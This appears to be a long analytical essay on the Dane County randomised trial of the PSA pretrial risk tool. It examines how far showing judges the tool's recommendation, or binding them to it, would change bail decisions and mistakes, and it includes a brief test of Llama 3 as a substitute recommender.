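Raji and Liu mainly model a judge who ignores the printout when she rarely sees it. Suppose that when she and the tool disagree, the probability that she follows it is 0.2 + 0.4 × (share of her past cases with a printout). Suppose also that the tool recommends cash bail in 10 more cases per 100 than she would order. If she sees the printout in half her cases, she follows it 40% of the time, and it adds 4 bail orders per 100 cases in which she sees it. If she always sees it, she follows it 60% of the time, and it adds 6. A trial that randomly assigned printouts to half her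 cases would therefore miss a third of the tool's effect in daily use, when she would see it in every case.

A trial that shows the tool in half of cases can also overstate the effect of showing it in every case. A judge may discount "high risk" warnings more as she sees more of them, and so follow the tool less often. She may also trust the tool less after learning that it has made mistakes.

Raji and Liu reran the Dane County trial with simulated judges who respond in these ways. Changing how the printouts were distributed among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. Only 154 of the cases involved non-white women. Because the simulated judges were programmed to learn, the results show how much such learning could matter, but not whether the real judge learned anything.

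Imai and colleagues tested for spillover in the Dane County data and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind, because it reshuffles which cases had a printout but keeps the overall proportion the same. It might reveal a judge who reacts to her last few cases, but not one who has settled into a habit from seeing the tool half the time. The objection seems statistically right to me, though it leaves open how large any such habit was. Both Dane County papers restrict the analysis to each defendant's first arrest, but this does not remove the problem. It only stops a printout from one arrest from influencing the decision on the same person's next arrest.

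### Other things to randomise

Courts can leave other things to chance besides the printout in each case:

| What chance decides | What researchers can learn | Cases needed | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the judge sees the tool in this case | Exact difference between judge alone and judge with tool, and a range for the tool alone | Fewest, since each case counts separately | A judge who learns, or a defendant who returns in the other arm |
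| Whether judges see the tool for this defendant, at every arrest | The same | Slightly more, since repeat arrests of one person add less information | A judge who learns |
| Which judges have the tool | The effect of the tool in daily use | Many more, spread over many judges | Too few judges, or judges who compare notes |
| Which judge gets the case | How outcomes differ between lenient and strict judges | Many, but existing records may suffice | Judges who affect defendants in ways other than the bail decision |
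| Whether the recommendation becomes the order | Exact difference between the tool alone and the judge | About as many as when chance decides the printout | Lawyers or defendants who react to the rule |

Utah randomised by defendant, so a person arrested three times had a printout either every time or never. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a similar step in Johnson County, where a trial assigned each person once so that nobody could move between the outreach and comparison groups in later months. This avoids mixing the two conditions within one defendant's history, but judges still see the tool for some defendants and not for others.

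Assigning the tool to judges deals with that problem, and Raji and Liu call for more trials with several judges. Such trials need many more cases, because cases before the same judge resemble one another. The standard correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per judge and r is the share of the variation in results that lies between judges. If each judge hears 500 cases and r is 1%, the factor is about 6. The 18,800 cases of the earlier calculation become about 113,000, heard by about 225 judges. A trial with only one judge in each arm could not separate the effect of the tool from the difference between the two judges, however many cases they heard. Assigning the tool to judges was therefore not realistic in Dane County, where one commissioner heard most of the cases.

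Many courts already assign cases to judges at random, which creates a natural experiment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reuses data of this kind that Green and Winik gathered on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, and compares new arrests within four years according to which judge each person got. Those judges were sentencing defendants, not setting bail, and they could differ in their use of both prison and probation, so a difference in new arrests might come from either. For bail, researchers can compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges, but that comparison alone doesn't measure the effect of showing a judge the tool.

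The most direct test of a binding rule would be to randomise the rule itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a trial could include an arm in which the tool's recommendation is the decision. Everyone whom the tool recommends for release would be released without cash bail, including people for whom a judge would have ordered it, and the court would see what they do. The same subtraction as before would give the exact difference in loss between the tool and the judge. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, the tool alone produced 560 releases without misconduct and 120 with it, while the judge produced 600 and 150. The tool would have 30 fewer false negatives and 40 more false positives, so it would be better than the judge if ℓ were below 0.75.

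The law may require a judge to decide, which is an obstacle to letting the algorithm decide randomly chosen cases. There is also a moral objection to ordering cash bail for someone by lot when the judge thinks it unnecessary. Lawyers might adapt as well. If Dane County's table were binding, a prosecutor could get cash bail by choosing one of the violent charges that trigger it.

A one-way version would avoid the worst of this. In randomly chosen cases, the county would require release without cash bail whenever the tool recommends it, and let the judge decide the rest. Nobody would get cash bail because of the rule, though some of the additional people released might miss court or harm someone. This would be enough to compare the full binding rule with the judge, because the comparison depends only on the outcomes of people the tool would release, all of whom would be released in the randomly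 chosen cases.

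## Did seeing the recommendation improve decisions in Dane County?

Seeing the recommendation did not detectably improve decisions in the interim data. The commissioner followed the recommendation somewhat more often when he saw it, but he made about as many mistakes as when he didn't, and defendants missed court and were arrested again about as often. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

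### How the county and its researchers ran the trial

The Access to Justice Lab, a group at Harvard Law School that runs randomised experiments in courts, designed the trial with the county. Arnold Ventures, which had paid for the development of the PSA, helped to fund the research and gave the county a grant to hire the staff who calculated the scores. It also hired a contractor, led by one of the tool's original developers, to train local officials. Arnold Ventures' stake in the result is a reason for some care, although the results so far are not very favourable to the tool.

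The county started using the PSA in April 2017. Randomisation ran from the middle of that year to the end of 2019, about 30 months. It was extended by six months because the first year had only about 2,200 eligible hearings, rather than the 3,000 or more expected from earlier years.

Two assessors searched Wisconsin court records, an FBI database and public records from other places for each arrested person. Software then calculated the scores and would print them only if the case number was even. The court clerk usually read the number aloud at the hearing, so anyone present could notice a missing printout. Greiner and colleagues are confident that all but a few cases followed this rule. The two groups were also similar, with average NCA scores of 3.59 and 3.56 and average ages of 33.8 and 33.6.

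The printout showed the scores, the violence flag, the DMF recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. The prosecutor and the defender also got copies, usually only minutes before the hearings. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of the recommendation, the scores, a carefully researched criminal record, and lawyers who had read the same printout. It can't separate the effects of these parts, which matters because a county could easily give its judges the researched record without a recommendation.

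Jason Hanson, the commissioner in most of the cases, told the researchers that he looked first at the FTA score and any missed court dates in the past two years. He next checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and then looked at the NCA score. He gave the recommendation less attention, and the violence flag very little. He believed that the printout improved his decisions, and told Greiner he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or jail time.

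The interim report by Greiner and colleagues covers 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months, with one year of follow-up instead of the planned two. The later papers keep only each person's first arrest in that period, which leaves 1,891 cases. In the file that Imai and colleagues analysed, 558 of these defendants (30%) missed court, 523 (28%) had a new arrest or citation, and 109 (6%) had one for a violent offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues reported a new arrest rate of 25% from a slightly updated file.

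### More agreement, but as many bail orders

The printout most clearly affected how often the commissioner's order matched the recommendation. The counts come from Ben-Michael and colleagues, who group all cash bail orders together regardless of amount.

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with tool (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without cash bail | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge released, tool recommended cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
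| Judge ordered cash bail, tool recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge's order matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true increase probably lies between about 1.7 and 9.5 points. Hanson still departed from the recommendation in almost a quarter of the cases where he had the printout.

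The printout seems to have made the judge more likely to follow the tool's recommendation, whether it was release or cash bail. When the tool recommended release, he ordered cash bail in 14.9% of cases without the printout and 11.4% with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, he ordered it in 43.3% of cases without the printout and 51.6% with it. The increase is larger than chance would easily produce, but the decrease is borderline. The two changes nearly cancel out in the overall release rate, which makes it look as if he ignored the printout. He released 74.8% of defendants without cash bail when he decided alone and 74.4% when he had the tool.

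Greiner and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger set of 2,262 arrests. When the commissioner had the printout, defendants with an NCA score of 2 were more likely to get a signature bond, and those with scores of 4, 5 or 6 were less likely to. Dane County's table does not recommend cash bail for an NCA score of 4 alone, so Hanson may have been reacting to the number more than to the recommended order, which would fit his account of how he read the sheet. The evidence for this is weak, though, because some of these defendants would also have had a high FTA score or a violence flag.

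The printout also made cash bail more likely for defendants with the violence flag, even though Hanson said he paid the flag little attention. County staff suggested that these defendants tend to have long records, which the printout showed more clearly than the court's system did. If so, part of the effect came from the clearer record rather than from any score or recommendation.

Greiner and colleagues report one further effect as strong. The variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the printout, which they take as a sign of more uniform decisions. I would not put much weight on this, because the amounts ran from zero (for signature bonds) to $1 million, and the test they used is unreliable for data so lopsided. In a group of 1,131 cases, two extra $1 million bonds would be enough to account for both the gap in variance and the gap of about $1,600 in average bail.

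### Missed court dates, new arrests and mistakes

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the orders they replace. The next table applies the subtraction explained earlier to the counts Imai and colleagues published for the two arms. Each figure is the change per 100 cases when the commissioner had the printout, with a 95% interval in brackets.

| Outcome | Defendants with this outcome | False negatives | False positives | All mistakes (ℓ = 1) |
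|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date (FTA) | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.6) | +0.2 (−3.6 to +4.0) | +0.6 (−3.9 to +5.1) | +0.8 (−6.6 to +8.1) |
| New arrest or citation (NCA) | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) | −1.1 (−4.8 to +2.7) | −0.7 (−5.2 to +3.8) | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| New violent arrest or citation (NVCA) | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.6) | +1.2 (−2.9 to +5.3) | +2.0 (−3.0 to +7.0) |

Every interval includes zero. The best estimates are that mistakes about new arrests fell slightly, while mistakes about missed court dates and violence rose slightly. Changing the cost ratio ℓ would not turn an apparent harm into a benefit, or the reverse, because for each outcome the estimated changes in false negatives and false positives have the same sign.

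These are simple differences, not adjusted for defendants' records. Ben-Michael and colleagues make that adjustment in their published analysis of new arrests, and they also find no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. The adjustment may have narrowed the intervals a little, but a range of about seven mistakes per 100 cases in either direction is wide for a decision that a busy court makes thousands of times a year.

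The effect on time in jail is even less certain. Greiner and colleagues estimate that the printout led to between 10.5 fewer and 2.9 more days in jail before the end of the case, averaged over all defendants. A reduction of ten days per defendant would be a very large benefit by any of the valuations discussed earlier, but the data neither establish nor rule out a reduction that large.

Imai and colleagues took a different approach, estimating what each defendant would do under each possible order. They estimated that 67% of defendants would appear in court whatever the commissioner ordered and 20% would miss court regardless. The other 13% would miss court if released on a signature bond but would appear under cash bail, about half of them only if the amount exceeded $1,000. A useful printout should lead to fewer bail orders for the 67% and more for the 13%. The printout made little difference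 to the orders in any group, and the same was true when defendants were grouped by new arrests instead of missed court dates. When they were grouped by violent arrests, there were signs that the printout led to harsher orders for the riskier groups, but the evidence was inconclusive.

The researchers did not have everything the lawyers told the commissioner, so they repeated this analysis allowing for a modest amount of hidden information, and the results were largely the same. The simple subtraction does not require this allowance, and neither approach shows any sign of a large overall effect.

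### Did the overrides become more accurate?

Hanson's orders departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when he saw the printout and 30.1% when he didn't. He might have dropped only his weaker departures, which would make the remaining ones more accurate on average.

To check this, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the two arms across all defendants who received the same recommendation. Looking only at the overrides would be misleading, because the printout changes which cases become overrides. Of every 100 defendants recommended for cash bail, Hanson released about 57 without the printout and 48 with it. If those nine extra bail orders were well chosen, they should mostly reduce the number of false negatives rather than the number of correct releases.

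In the interim data, the differences resembled those in the full sample, with no clear improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge does not necessarily override the tool correctly. That is a fair summary, but it doesn't show that his overrides were bad, because the comparison tests whether the printout improved them. The comparison also rests on fewer cases in each half of the sample than the overall result does.

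### What the null result can and cannot exclude

Taken literally, the interval for new arrests puts the printout's effect somewhere between preventing about 9 mistakes per 100 cases and adding about 5.5. Most courts would want to know about some of the effects in that range.

The agreement table gives a tighter limit on the benefit. If the printout only ever moved Hanson towards the recommendation, it changed his order in about 5.6 of every 100 cases, so it can't have prevented more mistakes than that. A trial of this size can reliably detect only an improvement of about 10 per 100 or more, so it was likely to find no significant improvement in accuracy even if every change corrected a mistake.

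More realistically, if seven in ten of the changed orders corrected a mistake and three in ten introduced one, the printout would prevent about 2.2 mistakes per 100 cases. Detecting that would take even more cases, roughly 20,000 in each arm. The null result is therefore decent evidence that showing this printout to this commissioner did not greatly change his decisions, but weak evidence about the quality of the recommendations, because he either already agreed with or rejected most of them.

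Hanson said he already considered most of the tool's inputs important, and he could look up Wisconsin court records himself, which may explain the small effect on his orders. A judge without quick access to a defendant's record might gain more from the tool. The county was also fairly lenient before the trial. Between 2012 and 2016, 72% of arrested people received only a signature bond, which left less room to increase releases than in a court that orders cash bail by default.

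The result is also limited because it comes from one commissioner. More cases from Hanson would give a better estimate of how he uses the tool, but little information about how much judges differ. Some local evidence suggests that they do. Judges who reviewed bail later in a case also had access to the printouts, but few chose to consult them. Hanson was willing to read them, and the county had prepared carefully, so the effect might be even smaller in a less enthusiastic court.

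His own account also supports the worry that the two arms influenced each other. As he became familiar with the tool, he thought he got better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout, although he recognised that the assessors had access to more records than he did. The spillover test that Imai and colleagues ran could reliably detect only a large effect. It had about an 80% chance of a positive result if the odds of a harsher order were about 2.7 times as high after a hearing day on which every case had a printout as after a day on which none did.

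Another difficulty is that defendants could hear about the printout. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily referred to it when he announced his decision, and that an assessor often spoke up if nobody had mentioned it. Imai and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that defendants might not know about the printout and would not care about it. But a defendant who has just heard that he is likely to miss court may take more care to attend, or may give up on the process. Either response would distort the estimated change in mistakes. It would not affect the agreement table, which depends only on the orders, and the comparison of missed court dates and arrests would still measure the effect of the whole procedure.

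Gaps in the records probably matter less. The researchers could not see arrests outside Wisconsin, or arrests in other Wisconsin counties that never led to charges. These gaps should be similar in both arms, but they hide some misconduct, which makes any effect harder to detect. The interim report also leaves out about 240 cases with no recorded outcome in court. Omitting them could bias the comparison if the printout affected how long cases took. Greiner and colleagues were still investigating those cases when they wrote the report.

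### What the remaining cases could add

Greiner and colleagues planned to publish a final report in the summer of 2022 if the county supplied its data early that year. Ben-Michael and colleagues were still using the interim data, which covered about 40% of the enrolled cases, when they published their paper in September 2025. They asked readers to treat the findings as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final results.

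The complete data, with two and a half times as many cases, would shrink the margin of error for mistakes about new arrests from about 7.3 to about 4.6 per 100. That could be enough to detect a benefit or harm near the edge of the current range, but the margin would still be too wide to detect a reduction of two mistakes per 100, which is about as much as one could reasonably expect if the commissioner's response to the printout stayed the same.

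Trials with other judges could add more evidence. By August 2020 the lab had started three in another state, where software assigned the printout by person instead of by case, and the lab was also checking the accuracy of the scores in four counties. Greiner and colleagues note that their attempts to set up the tool and run trials elsewhere differed in many ways from the smooth operation in Dane County. The Utah trial has since produced results from courts where the judge decides without a hearing, so nobody reads a score aloud to the defendant.

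## What can the Dane County trial say about a rule that judges must follow?

No arm of the trial required the commissioner to follow the recommendation, so nobody observed a binding rule. But county staff calculated a recommendation in every case, so the data still set limits on how such a rule would have performed. In the interim data, it would have produced more needless bail orders than the commissioner did. Whether it would have prevented enough missed court dates and new arrests to make up for them depends on how much weight those harms get relative to needless bail, and partly on outcomes that nobody saw.

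### Only disagreements matter

A binding recommendation makes no difference when the judge would have given the same order anyway. In the arm without the printout, the commissioner's order matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases. Nobody knows how many of those orders were mistakes, but the number is the same under both systems, so it does not affect the comparison.

The remaining cases are disagreements. In 20.7% of all cases, the commissioner released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Call these lenient disagreements, since the judge was more lenient than the tool. In 9.4% of all cases, he ordered cash bail for someone whom the tool recommended releasing. Call these harsh disagreements. A binding rule would reverse the commissioner's order in both, with these effects on the loss:

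| | Would cause no trouble | Would miss court or face a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient disagreement: release becomes cash bail | Adds a false positive: +ℓ | Removes a false negative: −1 |
| Harsh disagreement: cash bail becomes release | Removes a false positive: −ℓ | Adds a false negative: +1 |

Court records show which column applies to lenient disagreements, because the commissioner released these people and the court could observe what they did. Nobody knows which column applies to harsh disagreements.

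Take ℓ = 1, so that all mistakes count alike, and let s be the share of people in lenient disagreements who misbehaved. Per 100 cases, the binding rule would remove 20.7 × s mistakes and add 20.7 × (1 − s), a net change of 20.7 × (1 − 2s). In the harsh disagreements, the rule would remove 9.4 mistakes if none of the people would have misbehaved, and add 9.4 if all of them would have. So the total change is

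20.7 × (1 − 2s), plus or minus 9.4.

If s is 0.30, the binding rule would have led to anything from 1.1 fewer mistakes per 100 cases to 17.7 more. If s is 0.05, which might be realistic for violent arrests, it would have led to between 9.2 and 28.0 more. At ℓ = 1, the judge is certain to be better if s is below about 0.27, and the tool is certain to be better only if s is above about 0.73.

This calculation doesn't need a randomised trial. A county that scores every defendant but doesn't show the scores to its judges could do it with ordinary court records. The answer is less useful the more often judges are harsher than the tool. If a court's judges were harsher in half of all cases, the calculation would be uncertain by 50 mistakes per 100 cases in either direction.

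### How the second arm narrows the range

Randomisation helps because the commissioner made somewhat different decisions when he had the printout, so the two arms let us observe the behaviour of somewhat different defendants. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants and the tool recommends release for 640 in each. These counts are invented, but the numbers released are close to those in Dane County.

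| Of the 640 people recommended for release | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 100 | 96 |
| Released and not arrested again | 445 | 474 |
| Given cash bail, so baseline outcome unknown | 95 | 70 |
| Number who would be arrested again if all 640 were released | 100 to 195 | 96 to 166 |

Because cases were assigned at random, the true number in the last row should be the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. It must therefore be between 100 and 166. In the arm without the printout, 100 of these people are already accounted for, so at most 66 of the 95 people given cash bail would have been arrested again. Without the second arm, the limit would have been all 95. At ℓ = 1, the range for the total change in mistakes narrows from 190 to 132 per 1,000 cases.

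Ben-Michael and colleagues also make this comparison separately for defendants with similar records and then average the results. This can narrow the range further, because the arm that gives the tighter limit may differ between kinds of defendant. But combining the arms relies on the earlier condition that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's order, which the wider range from a single arm does not require.

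### The general formula

For any cost ratio, adding up the four effects in the disagreement table gives

loss of tool alone − loss of judge = (1 + ℓ) × (H − V) + ℓ × (a − b).

Here a is the share of cases that are lenient disagreements, and b is the share that are harsh disagreements. V is the share of all defendants who were released in a lenient disagreement and then misbehaved. H is the share of all defendants who were given cash bail in a harsh disagreement and would have misbehaved if released. The records give a, b and V, but not H.

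To write the limits on H, let Y be 1 for misconduct, D be 1 if the judge orders cash bail, and A be 1 if the tool recommends it, with 0 for the opposite in each case. P₀ and P₁ are the shares in the arms without and with the printout. When the comparison is with the judge alone, the limits are

lowest H = max{P₀(Y=1, D=0, A=0), P₁(Y=1, D=0, A=0)} − P₀(Y=1, D=0, A=0)

highest H = P(A=0) − P₀(Y=1, D=0, A=0) − max{P₀(Y=0, D=0, A=0), P₁(Y=0, D=0, A=0)}.

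In the invented example, the lowest H is 100 − 100 = 0 per 1,000 and the highest is 640 − 100 − 474 = 66. To compare the tool with a judge who sees the printout, we use that arm's values of a, b and V, and replace P₀ with P₁ wherever it appears outside the curly brackets.

*Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, gives the exact versions of the bounds, which allow for defendants' records. The bounds are "sharp", which means that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. Their width is (1 + ℓ) times the gap between the highest and lowest H, so the range widens as needless bail orders get more weight. The bounds assume that the defendants and charges stay as they were in the trial, so the real result could fall outside the range if prosecutors adapted to a binding table.

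### What the interim data show

The estimates for new arrests come from Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The table shows what the change per 100 cases would have been if the recommendation had been binding. The upper ends for all mistakes are the sums of the upper ends in the two rows above.

| Mistakes about new arrests | Compared with judge alone | Compared with judge with tool |
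|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| False positives | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All mistakes (ℓ = 1) | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

These ranges reflect only the missing outcomes and don't include sampling error. Even accounting for sampling error, the rise in false positives compared with the judge alone is statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same for missed court dates and violent arrests. They generally found no significant difference in false negatives.

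We can also use the estimates to bound s roughly. The lower end for false negatives means that V was at least 4.0 per 100 cases, and the upper end means that it was at most about 7.4, since H can't exceed 9.4. Dividing these bounds by 20.7 gives an s, the share of people in lenient disagreements who were arrested again, of between 19% and 36%, so 0.30 is realistic for new arrests.

The binding rule does better against the judge with the tool than against the judge alone, because in this file the printout is estimated to make the commissioner's decisions slightly worse. It adds 4.2 mistakes about new arrests per 100 cases, with a standard error of 3.6. The counts from the older file, discussed earlier, showed a reduction of 1.7. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the change of sign between two versions of the same data is another reason not to rely on either.

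To allow for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues run two tests at each cost ratio. They prefer the judge if the lower end of the range is significantly above zero, because the tool is then worse even if every hidden outcome favours it. They prefer the tool if the upper end is significantly below zero. In all other cases they call the comparison ambiguous. They tried cost ratios from 0.01 to 100, with these results for the judge alone against the tool alone:

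| Outcome | Defendants with this outcome | Judge alone preferred if ℓ is at least | Tool alone preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date (FTA) | 18% | 1.63 | Never |
| New arrest or citation (NCA) | 25% | 1.78 | Never |
| New violent arrest or citation (NVCA) | 5% | 0.35 | Never |

The figure for new arrests comes from the published article, and the other two come from the October 2024 preprint. If a false positive leads to a month in jail, anyone who accepts even the lower prices for jail discussed earlier would put ℓ far above 1.63 for missed court dates. If the defendant pays bail within the hour, ℓ might well be lower.

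The published abstract's conclusion that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" goes a little further than these results. Accuracy in the ordinary sense means ℓ = 1, and at that value the difference for the whole sample is significant only for violent arrests. The preprint's introduction also claims a significant difference in total mistakes for missed court dates, but that is inconsistent with a threshold of 1.63. The article's closing discussion is more careful and says that decisions by the tool alone "may underperform".

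The results also vary between groups of defendants. Among non-white defendants, the tool alone made significantly more mistakes in total about new arrests than the judge alone. For white defendants and for women, the comparison was ambiguous at every cost ratio, both for new arrests and for missed court dates. Women made up only about a fifth of the sample, but white defendants made up just over half.

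### Why low cost ratios leave the answer open

It may seem odd that the tool never wins, even at ℓ = 0.01, where a hundred needless bail orders count no more than one new arrest. The tool orders more cash bail than the commissioner did, so one might expect it to win easily when bail costs almost nothing. Shin's estimates allow us to work out the range at any cost ratio, before sampling error:

| Cost ratio ℓ | Change in loss per 100 cases, tool alone against judge alone |
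|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.9 to +2.1 |
| 0.1 | −3.3 to +3.2 |
| 0.25 | −2.3 to +5.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 to +9.6 |
| 1 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| 1.78 | +8.0 to +24.6 |

The tool's recommendations are harsher overall than the commissioner's decisions, but a binding rule would also have released the 9.4% of defendants for whom he set cash bail against the recommendation. If most of them would have been arrested again, releasing them would have done more harm than the rule's extra bail orders prevented. The commissioner had the police account and heard from the lawyers, so he might have had good reasons in these cases, but nobody can check because he didn't release these defendants.

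For the binding rule to produce more false negatives than the commissioner did, at least 43% of the people in harsh disagreements would have to have been arrested again, and as many as 79% if V was at the top of its estimated range. Only 25% of all defendants had a new arrest, and the tool rated the people in harsh disagreements as relatively safe, so the commissioner would have needed a good deal of skill to pick out a group with a rate of 43%. The tool alone therefore probably had fewer false negatives, but that conclusion rests on a judgment about the commissioner's skill, which the trial does not test.

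Suppose V was 5 per 100 cases, which is within the estimated range. If 25% of the people in harsh disagreements would have been arrested again, the binding rule would have been better than the judge alone for any ℓ below about 0.33. If 40% would have been arrested again, the rule would have been better only for ℓ below about 0.13.

Between ℓ = 0.6 and ℓ = 1.78, the estimated range lies entirely above zero, and the test is ambiguous only because the sample is small. If the estimates stay the same, the full trial data will push the threshold of 1.78 down towards 0.6. More cases can't push it below 0.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from people whose outcomes are missing. Only releasing some of them, or making assumptions about them, would resolve that uncertainty.

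A reader with a very low ℓ should also hesitate before choosing the Dane County table. At ℓ = 0.1, the break-even rule is to require cash bail whenever the chance of a new arrest exceeds about 9%. With an average rate of 25%, that would mean cash bail in a large share of cases, far more than the table recommended. At this ratio, the table would compare well with the commissioner mainly because it was harsher, and an even harsher table would do better still.

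### The score or the cut-off?

The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the commissioner working alone ordered it in 25%. Replacing his decisions with the tool's recommendations would have added a net total of about 10.7 bail orders per 100 cases. If x of those net extra orders went to people who would have misbehaved, false negatives would fall by x and false positives would rise by 10.7 − x. When the two errors count equally (ℓ = 1), the tool does better than the commissioner only if x is more than half of 10.7, or about 5.4.

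That test is hard to pass when misconduct is uncommon. About 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Even if the binding rule had caught all of those the commissioner released, it could have reduced false negatives by at most about 5 per 100 cases, while raising false positives by at least 5.7. At ℓ = 1, the tool was therefore almost certain to do worse than the judge on violent arrests, however well its scores predicted them. The table prescribed bail in many cases and few people were arrested for violence. Those two facts were available before anyone compared the judge's choices with the tool's, and they explain most of the result for violent arrests, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as one of the clearest.

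For new arrests, x can lie anywhere between −2.0 and 4.0. Picking 10.7 people at random would have given an x of about 2.7, which is within this range, so the extra orders may have picked out risky people better than random selection, worse or equally well. The trial therefore gives a reason to reject Dane County's cut-offs at moderate and high cost ratios, but it doesn't show that the scores are worse than the commissioner at telling risky people from safe ones.

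A fairer test of the scores would use a table that orders cash bail as often as the judge does. Lenient and harsh disagreements would then be equally common (a = b), and the formula would reduce to (1 + ℓ) × (H − V). Whether the tool is better would depend only on whether it orders cash bail for more of the people who would misbehave than the judge does, regardless of the cost ratio. Neither the article nor the preprint reports this comparison, although the public data include the scores needed for it.

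Such a test would probably have been inconclusive. Suppose the matched table disagreed with the commissioner in 15 cases per 100 in each direction, and 5 of the 15 people he released were arrested again. Without the second arm, the change in false negatives could be anything from −5 to +10, and the comparison would be ambiguous at every cost ratio. With data from one arm alone, the lower end of the range can be above zero only if a is larger than b. This method can therefore show that a tool is worse than a judge only when the tool is harsher, though the second arm can relax this condition slightly. If a tool was just as harsh as the judge but chose the wrong people, the result would usually be ambiguous.

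The comparison also leaves out the option of never ordering cash bail, which can be the best choice when misconduct is rare. The formula covers this option, because releasing everyone is a rule with a recommendation for each case. Under that rule, each of the commissioner's bail orders counts as a harsh disagreement, and there are no lenient ones. At ℓ = 0.35, the point from which the commissioner beats the tool on violent arrests, releasing everyone would beat the commissioner unless more than 26% of the people he gave cash bail would have been arrested for violence. With an overall rate of 5%, a figure that high is hard to believe. If violence were the only concern, the evidence against the table would be even stronger evidence for ordering less bail than the commissioner did. Missed court dates and other new arrests are more common, so the case for releasing everyone is weaker for them.

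### A language model in place of the tool

The method can assess any set of recommendations, including ones that no judge ever saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to compare the commissioner with Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts about each defendant that the PSA uses, and asked for a 0 (release) or a 1 (cash bail) followed by an explanation. They fixed a setting so that the model always returned the same answer to the same prompt.

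Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioner. It would have produced substantially more false positives for all three outcomes, overall and among men, women, white and non-white defendants. Differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The preprint also reports that Llama 3 would have made more mistakes in total.

This is weak evidence about language models, even for its time. The prompt's instructions were to order cash bail if the risks were "too high" and to release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. The prompt did not include a cost ratio or how often people in Dane County miss court, so the model had to use its own cut-off, and a different wording might have produced a more lenient one. The model also had only the recorded facts, without the police account or anything the lawyers said. The test shows how one model combined a short list of facts under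 one prompt, and the doubt about scores and cut-offs applies to it as much as to the PSA.

Llama 3 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a test of a newer model by this method as of October 2026. Recent work on language models and bail has mostly tried to predict how courts will rule. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) mentions several systems that predict the outcome of bail applications in India. One of them, described in *IBPS* (2025), is a language model that predicts the ruling and drafts a rationale. Its developers assembled 150,430 Indian High Court bail judgments, with details such as age, health, criminal history and time in custody.

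Success at that task is weak evidence on whether a court should be bound by the model. A model that predicted every order correctly would repeat the judge's mistakes, so its loss would equal the judge's. To find out whether a current model would do better, we would have to compare its recommendations with what released defendants went on to do. This would take little work for Dane County, because Shin's code accepts any list of recommendations for the 1,891 cases. But the data have been public for years, so a new model may have been trained on them.

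## In which cases, if any, should the judge follow the recommendation?

Always following the recommendation can produce worse results overall than leaving decisions to the judge, yet still produce better results for some defendants. In the interim data from Dane County, the only defendants for whom following it might be better are a small group with the violence flag and high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. The estimated gain is tiny, and the method used to find it heavily favours cases in which the tool recommends cash bail. A county using a different criterion could reasonably require its judges to follow the tool mainly where it recommends release.

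### Learning a partial rule

A partial rule gives each combination of scores, x, a value π(x), which is 1 if the judge must follow the recommendation and 0 if she decides for herself. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose a rule in these steps:

1. For each combination of scores, estimate U(x), the worst change in loss that the data allow if the judge has to follow the tool. This is the upper end of the bounds, calculated for defendants of that kind.
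2. Average π(x) × U(x) over all defendants to get the rule's worst-case change in loss.
3. Do this for every rule of a permitted shape and keep the one with the lowest result.

A rule that never binds the judge has a result of 0. Another rule can replace it only if its result is negative, meaning that it reduces the estimated loss even if we assume every hidden outcome is the one least favourable to the tool.

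The permitted rules are either increasing or decreasing, and Ben-Michael and colleagues tried both. Under an increasing rule, if the judge must follow the tool at some combination of scores, she must also follow it when any of the scores is higher. Under a decreasing rule, she must also follow it when any of the scores is lower.

The restriction makes it harder to mistake noise for a pattern. Two six-level scores have 36 combinations, which allow about 69 billion rules, but only 924 of those are increasing. Some combinations in Dane County had only one or two defendants, so an unrestricted search would pick out those where a couple of people happened to have a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a learned rule can fall further short of the best available rule when the permitted rules are more complex. They also say that simple, transparent rules are often preferable even if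 they lose some accuracy. However, the restriction rules out binding the judge only in the middle of the scale.

### Why recommendations of release rarely pass

Consider a group for whom the tool always recommends cash bail. The judge releases a share a of them, and a share s of those released have a new arrest. Requiring her to follow the tool changes only the orders for the people she released, and the court knows what they did. The change in loss is

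U = a × [ℓ − (1 + ℓ) × s].

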